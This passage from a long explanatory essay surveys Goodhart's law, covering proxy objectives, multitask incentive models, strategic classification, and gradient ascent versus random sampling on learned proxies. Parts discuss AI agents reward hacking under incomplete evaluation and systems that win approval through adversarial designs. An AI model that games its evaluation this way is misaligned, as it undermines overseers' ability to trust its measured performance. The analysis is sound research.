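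Minimal Balance and Actual Balance still concern the long run. They can establish that the endpoint is bad, but not how soon the damage begins or how fast it grows. Under Actual Balance, true utility could fall from the first step or first rise for a long time. Neth notes that results about the short run would need more specific assumptions about the optimisation process.

### Proxies that include every attribute

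Leaving an attribute out is only one way to simplify a goal. Neth mentions a proxy that includes all the right attributes but weights them equally because nobody knows the correct weights. Another kind of proxy measures something that has no value in itself but correlates with the goal. Theorem 1 extends to this correlated kind, because its proof assumes that the proxy increases with the attributes it measures but doesn't assume that true utility does.

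The analysis of omitted attributes does not cover wrong weights, which can do as much damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that are strictly increasing in every attribute the designer cares about. It shows that such a proxy can be constructed to have its maximum at any state on the efficient frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Optimising the worst of these proxies can therefore reduce true utility to its lowest value on the frontier.

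In the recommender example, suppose the proxy is 100A + B + C + D. It rewards every attribute, but its highest score is at about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where true utility is only 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 reached with A + B, which ignores diversity and well-being. Including an attribute in the proxy prevents the optimiser from reducing it without gaining any of another attribute, but the optimiser may still give up too much of it for too small a gain. The result shows that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely a designer is to end up with one.

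Cross and colleagues also account for the search process in their definition of catastrophe. A proxy is catastrophic only if every optimiser, from every initial distribution over states, brings true utility to its minimum in the limit. They note that some proxies lead to harm under one optimiser and improvement under another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* removes this possibility by using a fixed rule for breaking ties.

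An example adapted from Cross and colleagues shows the difference. An AI agent controls the switches for two approaching trains. The designer assigns a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning and crashing. If the agent's proxy matches these values for the first three outcomes but gives the crash a score of 1, every optimiser that reaches the maximum causes a crash. Suppose instead that the proxy gives the crash 0.9, the same score as both trains going straight. An optimiser that gradually shifts probability towards higher scores will preserve the initial odds between these two outcomes. If they were equally likely at first, the average true value ends at 0.45. Another optimiser might always send both trains straight and get 0.9, and a third might always choose the crash and get 0.

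## How costs, starting points and available actions change the side effects

When all attributes share one budget, more of one means less of another. But effort on one task can also make a second task easier. The same bonus for reading scores can therefore have opposite effects on class discussion. One teacher may cut discussion to make time for drills, while another may find that pupils who read fluently are easier to draw into discussion.

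*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. A principal, such as a school, pays an agent, such as a teacher, who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. The paper starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the narrow skills on the test. In the model, either side can be right, depending on the teacher's cost of effort.

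### One bonus with opposite side effects

Suppose a teacher puts effort t1 into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort t2 into creative thinking, which no test measures. The school pays b for each unit of t1. The teacher also gets satisfaction worth m from each unit of t2, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some of this work without extra pay. The teacher chooses t1 and t2 to maximise

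b·t1 + m·t2 − (t1²/2 + t2²/2 + g·t1·t2)

The part in brackets is the cost of effort. Because of the squares, each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how the two tasks interact. At the best choice, a little more of either effort brings in exactly what it costs, so b = t1 + g·t2 and m = t2 + g·t1. Solving these equations gives

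t1 = (b − g·m)/(1 − g²) and t2 = (m − g·b)/(1 − g²)

The table shows what happens when m is 1 and the school raises the bonus from 1 to 1.5.

| Interaction g | Bonus b | Measured effort t1 | Unmeasured effort t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When g is positive, more of one effort makes the other harder, perhaps because the teacher gets tired, and economists call the efforts substitutes. When g is negative, more of one makes the other easier, as when preparing one lesson produces material for the next, and the efforts are complements. Each extra unit of bonus changes t2 by −g/(1 − g²), so the direction of the side effect depends only on the sign of g. If g is zero, the bonus does not change creative teaching.

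An agent can put effort into an unmeasured attribute it doesn't care about if that attribute complements the measured work. With m = 0, b = 1 and g = −0.5, the teacher still puts 0.67 units of effort into creative thinking because this makes the measured work easier. The theorem that a fixed budget drives unmeasured attributes to their lower bounds doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that increasing any attribute always uses more of the budget.

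The bonus can be worthwhile even if it harms creative teaching. With g at 0.5, each further unit of bonus raises t1 by 1.33 and reduces t2 by 0.67, so pupils lose on balance only if a unit of t2 is worth more than twice as much to them as a unit of t1. If we ignore the cost of risk to the teacher, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces here to B1 − g·B2, where B1 and B2 are the values of a unit of t1 and t2 to the school. With B1 at 1.5 and B2 at 1, the best bonus is 1 for substitutes (g = 0.5) and 2 for complements (g = −0.5). The formula gives a negative bonus if the measured work displaces something valuable enough.

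### When tasks compete for the same attention

In most of their applications, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on another. In one application, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and, on a fixed wage, is indifferent about how to divide them, so the contractor divides them as the homeowner wishes.

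With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor is no longer indifferent and puts all their attention into speed. In the model, a job done without care is worth nothing, so the best bonus is zero, even though the homeowner values punctuality and can measure it. Because the cost function has a different shape here, even the smallest bonus has the largest possible side effect, whereas a small bonus in the quadratic example had a small one.

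The principal can also change which tasks the agent has. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught creative thinking, paying the first a bonus for test scores would not reduce the teaching of creative thinking. An employer can forbid outside activities during working hours instead of paying more for the work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find this most useful where the work is hard to measure. But removing one side effect may leave another. If a factory pays by the piece and an inspector guarantees the quality of each piece, workers may still raise output by neglecting the machines.

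Some evidence on how firms pay people fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that the best predictor of a company using an in-house sales force rather than independent representatives was the perceived difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales. In fast food, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that strong incentives would draw a manager's attention away from assets that are hard to value. Because this evidence covers only what firms chose, it doesn't show how a bonus would have affected the unmeasured work.

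A measure can misdirect effort even when effort on one task doesn't change the agent's cost of effort on another. In the economist George Baker's 1992 model of incentive contracts, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, an imperfect measure of workers' contributions leads them to put effort in the wrong places, so the employer does best with weaker incentives than standard theory would suggest. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses a multitask model to describe performance measures by their distortion and risk. Risk comes from chance variation in the measure. Distortion is a mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the goal, and it can occur even in a measure with no chance variation.

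As a simple case of distortion, let g and m be 0 and let both kinds of effort be worth 1 per unit to the school. If the test rewards both equally, the best bonus is 1 and the total gain, after the cost of effort, is 1. If t2 doesn't affect the score, the best bonus is still 1 but the gain is only 0.5. Now suppose each unit of t2 lowers the score by half a point, perhaps because pupils start to challenge the test questions. Because the proxy itself now penalises creative work, the teacher cuts it below its usual level, the best bonus falls to 0.4, and the gain is only 0.1.

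### Improving or gaming the measure

Schools and employers often cannot observe effort, only features it produces, such as grades. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule based on such features leads people to improve and when it leads them to game the rule. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features at its own rate, and the evaluator sees only the features.

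Their main example is a class with a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework from the internet, or study, which raises both scores. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Studying is the slower way to raise either score alone, but matching one hour of it would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total.

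A teacher can therefore get the student to study by choosing suitable weights. If the test counts for half the grade, studying earns 2 points an hour and either kind of cheating earns 1.5. Studying earns at least as much as cheating when the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, cheating on it earns 2.4 points an hour, so the student spends all their time doing that.

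Now suppose the weights are equal but the material is harder, so that an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. An hour of cheating then adds 1.5 points to the weighted score, while an hour of studying adds 1. No other weights would make studying the better choice, because two thirds of an hour divided equally between cheating and copying gives the same two scores as an hour of studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under any rule that rewards higher features, the agent puts no effort into an action if other actions can achieve everything it does with less effort. They also proved the converse, that if no such replacement exists, some weighted sum of the features will produce the intended effort.

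The size of a student's effort budget doesn't affect whether a suitable grading rule exists, but it can affect which weights are right. To set the weights, the teacher also has to know how productive each action is, including how many points an hour of cheating earns, which few teachers know.

Proxies can encourage real improvement even if they use only features that have no effect on the true objective. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give an example in which X raises Y, the quality that the evaluator cares about, and Y raises Z, a visible sign of that quality. Changing Z directly does not affect Y. An employer might care about programming skill (Y), which comes from practice (X) and shows up in public code contributions (Z).

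The employer scores applicants by Z alone. Each applicant can change X by x and Z by z, at a cost of ½(C11·x² + C22·z²) + C12·x·z. Miller and colleagues scale the costs so that C11·C22 − C12² = 1. An applicant's best response is then to change Z by C11 and X by −C12, so true quality changes by −C12. If C11 and C22 are both 1.25, the score rises by 1.25 whether C12 is 0.75 or −0.75, but true quality falls by 0.75 when C12 is positive and rises by 0.75 when it is negative. In the negative case, practising makes it easier to contribute code. Miller and colleagues identify this as the complementarity that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

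They conclude that nobody can tell from the rule alone whether it encourages improvement. They also proved that designing rules to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) suggests finding such rules by trial. Its algorithm publishes different decision rules to different parts of a population, observes the outcomes, and finds the rule that improves them most, without knowing in advance which actions people can take. The method assumes that outcomes are a noisy linear function of people's features and requires an evaluator who can eventually measure the true outcome.

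The shape of the cost function also determines whether effort goes to one action or spreads over many. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) considers people who want to pass a threshold at the lowest cost. In one example, a patient can lower a risk score for heart disease by changing diet or taking a drug, and the doctor would prefer the diet. If the cost of each action is proportional to effort, the patient can minimise cost by putting all the effort into the action that lowers the score most per unit of cost. If the cost rises with the square of effort, the patient uses both, in proportion to how much each lowers the score per unit of cost.

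Suppose the drug is 1% better than the diet by this standard. The patient takes only the drug if costs are linear, but uses the drug and the diet almost equally if costs are squared. Efthymiou and colleagues also found that uncertainty can lead people to spread effort over several features even when costs are linear, and that people favour a feature when they expect its importance to be high and are fairly sure of it. A doctor who explained how much diet counts might therefore change what patients do without changing the score.

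The essay *When Goodharting is optimal* reaches a similar conclusion about the boundary of the feasible set. If the boundary is round, a small error in the proxy changes the outcome only slightly, but if it is flat, the same error can move the outcome to one end of the boundary. Suppose two attributes, x and y, matter equally to the designer, but the proxy is 0.6x + 0.4y. If x + y can be at most 10, the proxy is highest at x = 10 and y = 0. If instead x² + y² can be at most 100, the proxy is highest at about x = 8.3 and y = 5.5, while the designer's best outcome is about 7.1 for each.

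### The multitask model applied to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. The designer replaces the school, the AI agent replaces the teacher, and an evaluation system replaces the test. They conclude that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. They base this on axioms they think no alignment researcher should deny: output has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite.

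The result also depends on some less obvious assumptions. The agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, where a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the evaluation counts relative to the designer's objective. Each quality depends only on the effort put into it, with diminishing returns, and all effort comes from one budget.

For example, suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first, and λ is 0.5. The first quality then has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. Effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the first gets 80% of the effort and the second gets 20%. The designer would have wanted an equal split.

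When one kind of effort can serve two qualities, the agent doesn't always under-invest in the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. Suppose reasoning effort raises both accuracy, which the evaluation covers, and coherence, which it doesn't, while separate effort raises courtesy, which is also uncovered. If the three qualities are equally valuable and λ is again 0.5, the designer would want 80% of the effort to go into reasoning, but the agent puts in 90%. Courtesy therefore gets less effort than the designer wanted, and coherence gets more. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such correlations weaken the distortion, and say that some under-investment remains as long as the correlations are imperfect. In this example, that is true of courtesy but not of coherence.

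In the discussion under *When Goodharting is optimal*, its author distinguishes weak from strong positive interactions between goals. An interaction is weakly positive if progress on one goal makes the other easier to achieve from a fixed budget, as with the complements in the teacher's cost function. It is strongly positive if progress on one goal directly advances the other, as when better reasoning improves coherence. Wang and Huang's basic model includes neither kind of interaction.

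Wang and Huang measure against the best possible use of the budget, as in Neth's ideal proxy loss, rather than against the starting point. An agent that gives an unevaluated quality 20 out of a budget of 100 falls short of the ideal 50, but it does far better than an earlier agent that gave it 5 out of a budget of 10.

One of their corollaries is wrong as stated. It says that an evaluated quality gets too much effort whenever its distortion index, the weight the agent gives it divided by the weight the designer gives it, is above 1. Suppose the designer values three qualities at 1 each, the evaluation covers the first two with weights of 1.2 and 5, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1.1, 3 and 0.5. The first quality has an index of 1.1 but gets less than 12% of the effort, where the ideal is a third, because the second quality attracts so much more. To predict whether an agent will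 put too much effort into a quality, we also need to know the weights of all the qualities that compete with it.

Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because interactions between tools add more qualities. If each tool adds one quality and each pair of tools adds another, 10 tools add 55 qualities and 100 tools add 5,050. An evaluation team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. The arithmetic is right under these assumptions, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reward hacking grows without bound.

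In the square-root example with one evaluated quality and λ at 0.5, the designer loses 5% of the best attainable value when there are two qualities in total. With 101 qualities, the loss is only 0.5%, although coverage has fallen from a half to about 1%. The loss is smaller because the agent still gives some weight to what the designer wants, and the one evaluated quality is too small a part of the whole to divert much effort. If λ is 0.99, however, the same fall in coverage raises the loss from 29% to 80%. The effect of falling coverage therefore depends on how far the agent shares the designer's objective.

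### The nail factory as a causal graph

Costs and available actions determine which trade-offs an optimiser can make, and the starting point determines whether it has to make any. Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart*, the source of the oversized mould example, describes the nail factory as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Inputs such as the number of machines and the shape of the mould affect the number, size and strength of the nails, which together determine their value.

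The number of machines affects value only through the number of nails, which is the proxy, so the proxy is a good guide to how many machines to order. The shape of the mould affects both the number and the size of the nails, so a manager who chooses it by the proxy will accept smaller nails. Wentworth argues more generally that a proxy is safe if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the optimiser's choices to the true objective runs through it. Increasing the proxy must also always improve the objective, and this condition can fail because a factory can make more nails than anyone needs.

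The same proxy can therefore be safe for one decision and unsafe for another. A purchasing manager who controls only the number of machines can maximise the nail count without harming size, while an engineer who also controls the mould cannot. If someone later lets the purchasing manager choose cheaper steel, the manager's decisions can also affect the nails' strength, and the proxy is no longer a bottleneck.

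Parallel paths make harm possible but not certain. Wentworth argues that if the parameters of the graph are random, a change that raises the proxy is as likely to improve the other attributes as to harm them, just as a mould chosen at random is as likely to be too big as too small. Symmetry also supports this conclusion. If raising a proxy tended to lower every arbitrary quantity that nobody had optimised, it would also tend to lower the negative of that quantity, which is equally arbitrary. This is impossible, because a quantity rises when its negative falls. Any systematic harm must therefore come from something special about the attributes we care about.

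According to Wentworth, a system's starting point is special because someone has usually been improving the system already. In a nail factory, for example, everyone agrees to changes that would make more or better nails without making anything else worse, so those changes happen quickly. Only contested changes remain, such as making nails smaller to produce more of them. The factory is then at a Pareto optimum, a point on the efficient frontier.

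Pareto optimality guarantees only that pushing a proxy from such a point will harm at least one other objective, whereas the essay says it is certain to harm all of them. For example, a new mould might produce more nails, and stronger ones, but make them smaller. The loss can also be worth it, as Wentworth acknowledges. A needlessly perfectionist factory may be at a Pareto optimum but make far too few nails, and pressure to make more would do good until the factory passed the best balance.

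The argument is strongest for attributes that someone has defended, as when a quality department argues with the sales department about size. An attribute that nobody has paid attention to, such as the noise a factory makes for its neighbours, may be far from its best possible level, so a change that raises output could either reduce or increase the noise. Wentworth's account predicts systematic harm to attributes on which people have already done well, and no particular direction of change for those they haven't tried to improve. But if the quiet of the neighbourhood depends on resources that the factory can use, the budget argument still applies, whether or not anyone has tried to protect that quiet.

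### Choosing actions instead of states

The budget model lets an optimiser move each attribute separately, as long as the result stays within the budget. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, disputed this assumption after hearing a talk by Hadfield-Menell on the model. He argued that many things we value are highly correlated across easily reached states of the world, so it is hard to raise one without raising another. He added that it is harder still to raise two without raising a third, and that the difficulty grows with every attribute the proxy includes.

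These correlations arise because agents can change attributes only through their actions. A recommender chooses which posts to show, and each choice affects revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being at once. If there are far fewer kinds of action than attributes, agents cannot reach most combinations of attributes, including many that would score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* assumes a similar limit, since people in its model can change their features only in certain directions.

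Marks infers that at any given level of capability, a proxy can contain some error and still be good enough, because the system can't yet achieve what the proxy rewards without also achieving what the designer wants. A more capable system can do so in more cases, so the margin of error shrinks. Marks therefore describes the future as a race between the accuracy of the objectives that AI systems learn from people and the accuracy they need, and does not predict the outcome.

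An invented example shows how the margin can shrink. A recommender can take one of three actions, and the true objective is the sum of revenue, engagement and well-being. The proxy gives revenue and engagement full weight but may give well-being too little.

| Action | Revenue plus engagement | Well-being | True value | Weight on well-being needed to keep the recommender on better matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
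| Match posts to interests better | +2 | +0.5 | 2.5 | Any, if this is the only action |
| Promote outrage | +3 | −3 | 0 | More than 0.29, once this is available |
| Exploit each user's weaknesses | +6 | −6 | 0 | More than 0.62, once this is available |

The same proxy can improve or harm users' well-being depending on which actions are available. If a recommender can only match posts to users, it improves their well-being even when its proxy ignores well-being. If it can also promote outrage, that proxy leads to harm, but one that gives well-being half its true weight still works. The second proxy fails too once the recommender can exploit each user's weaknesses.

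But the margin need not shrink with every new ability. If the recommender discovered an action that added 7 to revenue and engagement and 3 to well-being, it would choose that action even under a proxy that left out well-being. The possible loss depends on how wrong the proxy is about the outcomes the system can bring about. If the error never exceeds ε for any of these outcomes, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value, because at worst the proxy score is ε too low for the best outcome and ε too high for the chosen one. This bound holds at every level of capability. Greater capability is dangerous when it adds outcomes for which ε is larger, as in extremal Goodhart.

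One commenter on Marks's argument went further, objecting that the budget model assumes from the start that trade-offs are unavoidable, which is false more often than not. The commenter still found the model useful for making an intuition precise, but wanted to choose a setting first and then investigate whether Goodhart's law appears in it. The teacher's cost function allows this kind of test because it permits both positive and negative interactions.

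Another commenter was more pessimistic than Marks and argued that accuracy falls behind capability in more possible worlds than it keeps pace. The burden of proof would then be on anyone who expects things to go well by default. But counting possible worlds is weak evidence without some idea of how likely each one is, and designers deliberately work towards the worlds where accuracy keeps pace.

The same commenter also suggested that an optimiser can set the unmeasured attributes to whatever helps and isn't too hard to reach, which need not be their worst values. The outcomes that satisfy the proxy include many besides the ones the designer wants, and the optimiser will probably aim for whichever are easiest to reach and maintain. If so, Marks's correlations protect an attribute only while the easy ways to get a high score also preserve it. With equal weights on the test and the homework,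 Kleinberg and Raghavan's student studies because studying earns 2 points an hour and cheating earns 1.5. If someone starts selling an answer key that adds 5 points to the test for each hour spent memorising it, cheating earns 2.5, and the student stops studying even though the grading scheme hasn't changed.

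## Random sampling and local search on the same proxy

Costs and available actions determine which outcomes score well on a proxy, but an optimiser still has to find one of them. Suppose two engineers design rockets using the same proxy, a score out of 100. One draws designs at random until a design scores 95. The other starts with a random design and repeatedly makes small changes in whichever direction raises the score fastest, stopping at 95. The second engineer is using gradient ascent, a form of local search, which moves from each candidate to a nearby one. (Gradient descent is the same method used to lower a quantity.) Both rockets score 95, but one may be more likely to fly than the other.

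Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the taxonomy of Goodhart effects, raised this question on the forum LessWrong in *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*. The question came from a worry about AI systems that model people to learn what they value. Garrabrant describes two procedures. In the first, an AI system designs rockets to meet written specifications, and people sample its designs until they approve of one. In the second, the system also has an accurate model of a human and optimises for the approval this model predicts, before people sample its designs in the same way.

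Garrabrant was more worried about the system with the human model. If approval plays no part in the design process, it can serve as an independent test of the finished design. But a system that has already searched for designs people approve of may have found ones that don't deserve approval. Garrabrant suspected that approval remains a good guide even when people sample many plans, but not when local search has optimised the plans for approval. One reason was adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a system to misjudge them.

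One commenter shared this intuition but attributed it to differences in optimisation strength. The commenter expected random sampling to produce a plan that people barely approve of, and local search to produce one with very high approval. Garrabrant's proposed experiment removes this difference by comparing outcomes with similar proxy scores. It would use one set of points drawn at random and a second set made by moving random points some distance uphill on the proxy, U. It would then keep only the points whose U scores fall in a narrow high band, and compare the two sets' average scores on the true objective, V.

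Without this step, we could not tell whether a difference in true value came from how far each method pushed the proxy or from how it got there. In the simplest case of regressional Goodhart, for example, the expected true value is half the proxy score. If gradient ascent reached a score of 10 and sampling reached 4, we would expect true values of 5 and 2 even if the choice of method made no difference. Among points that score 10, any gap in true value must come from which of those points each method tends to find.

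### An experiment with small neural networks

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen carried out an experiment of this kind and described it in a reply:

1. For the true objective, they used a neural network with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden layers of ten neurons. They trained it for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth and so alike that a proxy could learn them very easily.
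2. For the proxy, they trained a second network of the same design for 1,000 steps on the true objective's values at 50 random points.
3. They drew a million random points, then moved the same points 50 gradient steps uphill on the proxy.
4. They sorted both sets of points into narrow bands by proxy score. In each band, they subtracted the average true value of the random points from that of the points that had moved uphill.

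They did this ten times and averaged the results. The difference was fairly consistently negative, meaning that the points from gradient ascent were worse than random points with the same proxy score.

Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then fitted the proxy's gradient to the true objective's gradient at the sampled points, instead of fitting its values. The result reversed, and gradient ascent now found better points than random sampling at the same score. Garrabrant's intuition was therefore right for one proxy and wrong for the other, although the search method was the same.

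They also checked their method in two ways. First, wide bands could have distorted the comparison if one set of points had clustered near the top of each band, but with the final width the average proxy scores differed by at most 0.01. Second, they replaced gradient ascent with best-of-100, which draws 100 random points and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This gave the same results as plain random sampling, as it should, because best-of-100 chooses a winner by its score alone. Drawing more candidates makes high scores more common, but a winner that scores 0.9 is still no different on average from any other random point that scores 0.9. A search method can find points that differ on average from random points with the same score only if it uses something besides the scores of independent candidates, as gradient ascent does when it follows the slope from one point to the next.

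The experiment shows that the search method can matter in either direction, but it covers only small networks trained on random data. Manheim tried something similar with random polynomials and could not draw any useful conclusion. Another commenter thought random functions were the wrong setting and preferred a causal graph like the nail factory's.

### How steep the error is

John Maxwell explains in a reply why slopes matter. If the proxy U is the true value V plus an error W, the gradient of U is the gradient of V plus the gradient of W. Gradient ascent therefore mostly follows whichever of V and W is steeper at the current point. Random sampling does not use slopes, so only the sizes of V and W matter.

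The difference can also be large in the simplest regressional case, if the gradients of V and W are at right angles. A random point with a proxy score of 1 again has an expected true value of 0.5. Suppose a search instead starts where V and W are both zero and follows the proxy's gradient up to a score of 1. If V and W have constant steepnesses v and w along the way, V provides v²/(v² + w²) of the increase. The search then ends at a true value of only 0.1 if the error is three times as steep as the true objective, and at 0.9 if the true objective is three times as steep as the error.

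This could explain why the experiment's result reversed. A network can match the true objective closely at 50 points and still have the wrong slopes. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000x) never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. An error this small can do little damage even if the search follows it, so the most harmful errors for gradient ascent are both steep and large. Fitting the proxy to the true objective's gradients reduces the steep errors, and gradient ascent then has an advantage over sampling.

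Maxwell added that even a steep error doesn't make gradient ascent useless. If the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, moving up the proxy still tends to raise V, so Maxwell expected gradient ascent's best results to beat those from sampling. That could be true even if gradient ascent does worse than sampling at equal scores. With the steep error above, climbing to a score of 10 would give a true value of 1, provided the slopes stayed the same, while sampling only until the score reached 1.5 would give an expected true value of 0.75. But Maxwell also warned that a learned proxy's errors are probably larger for inputs unlike its training data, and the highest scores may come from such inputs.

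*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) compares the two gradients by the angle between them. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough step up the proxy also raises the true objective. Larger steps need a smaller angle, because the slope can change before the step ends. In the example above, the angle is about 72 degrees when the error is three times as steep as the true objective, and about 18 degrees when the true objective is three times as steep as the error.

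The angle can also change during a search. The essay's author trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on ten noisy data points. The training error, the proxy here, fell throughout. The error on new data fell for the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data, then began to rise as the angle passed 90 degrees. After 20 epochs the angle hovered just above 90. The later steps therefore did harm, even though the proxy and the search method had not changed.

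### Wide basins and narrow peaks

Another commenter expected local search to be safer than random sampling, and compared it to water flowing downhill in the United States. From a random starting point, water is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because the Mississippi's basin, the area that drains into it, is far larger. Similarly, designs that almost work surround every rocket that works, so a series of small improvements can lead there from many starting points. If a rocket instead wins approval by spelling out a message to the experimenter, a small change would ruin the message, so few paths should lead to that design.

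Maxwell described the opposite case, in which the error has many narrow peaks with broad bases. Random sampling rarely hits such a peak, but gradient ascent can reach it from anywhere on its base.

An invented example shows when each argument applies. A nail machine has a dial with settings from 0 to 100, and the proxy is its output in thousands of nails per hour. There are two ranges of settings with high output:

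- **The hill:** output rises from 0 at setting 0 to 10 at setting 44, stays at 10 until setting 46, then falls to 0 at setting 90.
- **The mesa:** output rises from 0 at setting 90 to 10 at setting 92, stays at 10 until setting 98, then falls to 0 at setting 100.

An engineer who tries random settings until output reaches 10 is three times as likely to stop on the mesa as on the hill, because the mesa's top is 6 units wide and the hill's is 2. If the engineer instead picks one random setting and turns the dial in whichever direction raises output, the search will end on the hill nine times out of ten, because every start between 0 and 90 leads there.

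An engineer could also combine the two methods by trying random settings and turning the dial by up to 4 units from each. The engineer can then reach the top of the hill from settings 40 to 50 and the top of the mesa from settings 90 to 100, so the two are equally likely. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen combined the methods in this way when they took 50 gradient steps from random points.

In the table, good nails have a true value of 9 and useless ones have a true value of 0.

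| Search method | Chance of ending on the hill | Chance of ending on the mesa | Average true value if only the hill makes good nails | Average true value if only the mesa makes good nails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Random settings, then up to 4 units uphill | 50% | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Random start, then uphill to the top | 90% | 10% | 8.1 | 0.9 |

All three methods reach the same score on the same proxy. The width of each peak's top determines what random sampling finds, and the width of each basin determines what gradient ascent finds. This leaves a gap in the argument about the rocket's message, because even if the message is fragile, that shows only that its peak is narrow at the top, not that its basin is narrow. If the model of human approval scored half-persuasive messages slightly higher than no message, a long slope could still lead gradient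 ascent to the complete message.

One-dimensional examples show that either method can do better, but not which does better in practice. *4.7 Local Search*, from an online AI textbook, also uses one-dimensional landscapes for intuition, but notes that real search spaces often have thousands or millions of dimensions and are very hard to visualise. Another commenter on Garrabrant's question pointed out that one can design problems where gradient descent finds worse solutions than non-local search, and others where it doesn't. To predict which method is safer for a particular proxy, we would need to know how the proxy's errors are distributed and how wide their basins are.

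### When the search itself has consequences

So far, only the final setting of the dial has mattered. But if the machine is running while the engineer turns the dial, customers also receive the nails it makes at the settings in between. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* separates these two situations. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on each, and only its final choice counts. Simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly tries out candidate solutions, is an example. A control process, such as the heat-seeking missile in Demski's essay, follows a single path through the world, and each decision affects both the result and the remaining options.

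The distinction affects whether the route to an outcome matters. In the recommender example, one route to the highest proxy score first wiped out diversity and well-being, then raised revenue and engagement. This would harm nobody in a simulation, but real users would experience it on a live platform. Demski gives a similar reason for not training a neural network on a live website: training can make performance much worse for a while before it improves.

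Demski counts local search as selection because all options remain available throughout, even though the algorithm considers only small changes to the current one. Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* places gradient descent somewhere between selection and control, because it moves through the space of options, but agrees that almost all actual uses of it are selection. Engineers could in theory build and launch a rocket at every step, but in practice they use a simulation, which is a proxy that may be wrong. Real tests can also have side effects. Elsewhere, Manheim imagines test launches that leave so much debris in space that later rockets may collide with it.

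The essay also questions how to measure optimisation pressure. Garrabrant had usually described the best of 2ⁿ random samples as n bits of optimisation, but doubted that this was a good model of other methods. Manheim argues that a long search isn't evidence of overoptimisation, since the method may be inefficient. On the nail machine, random sampling takes 12.5 tries on average to reach an output of 10, while gradient ascent reaches it from almost any single starting point.

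Manheim suggests other warning signs, such as extreme inputs, proxy scores far above those of most options, and a very tall and narrow peak. These are good reasons to examine a result more closely, but they don't show that it is bad. For example, the hill has the narrower peak, but it may be the one that makes good nails.

### Models that tie on the test

Machine learning provides a more realistic way to hold the score fixed. Training usually starts with random weights and goes through the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. If engineers train a model several times and change only the seed, the resulting models often get almost the same score on the standard test. Any differences in their other behaviour then come from where training started and the path it took.

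D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training process underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They contrasted this with a structural failure, in which the test rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. A model that relies on the ink will score well on such images, so we expect every well-trained model to have this defect. With underspecification, some models may have a defect and others may not.

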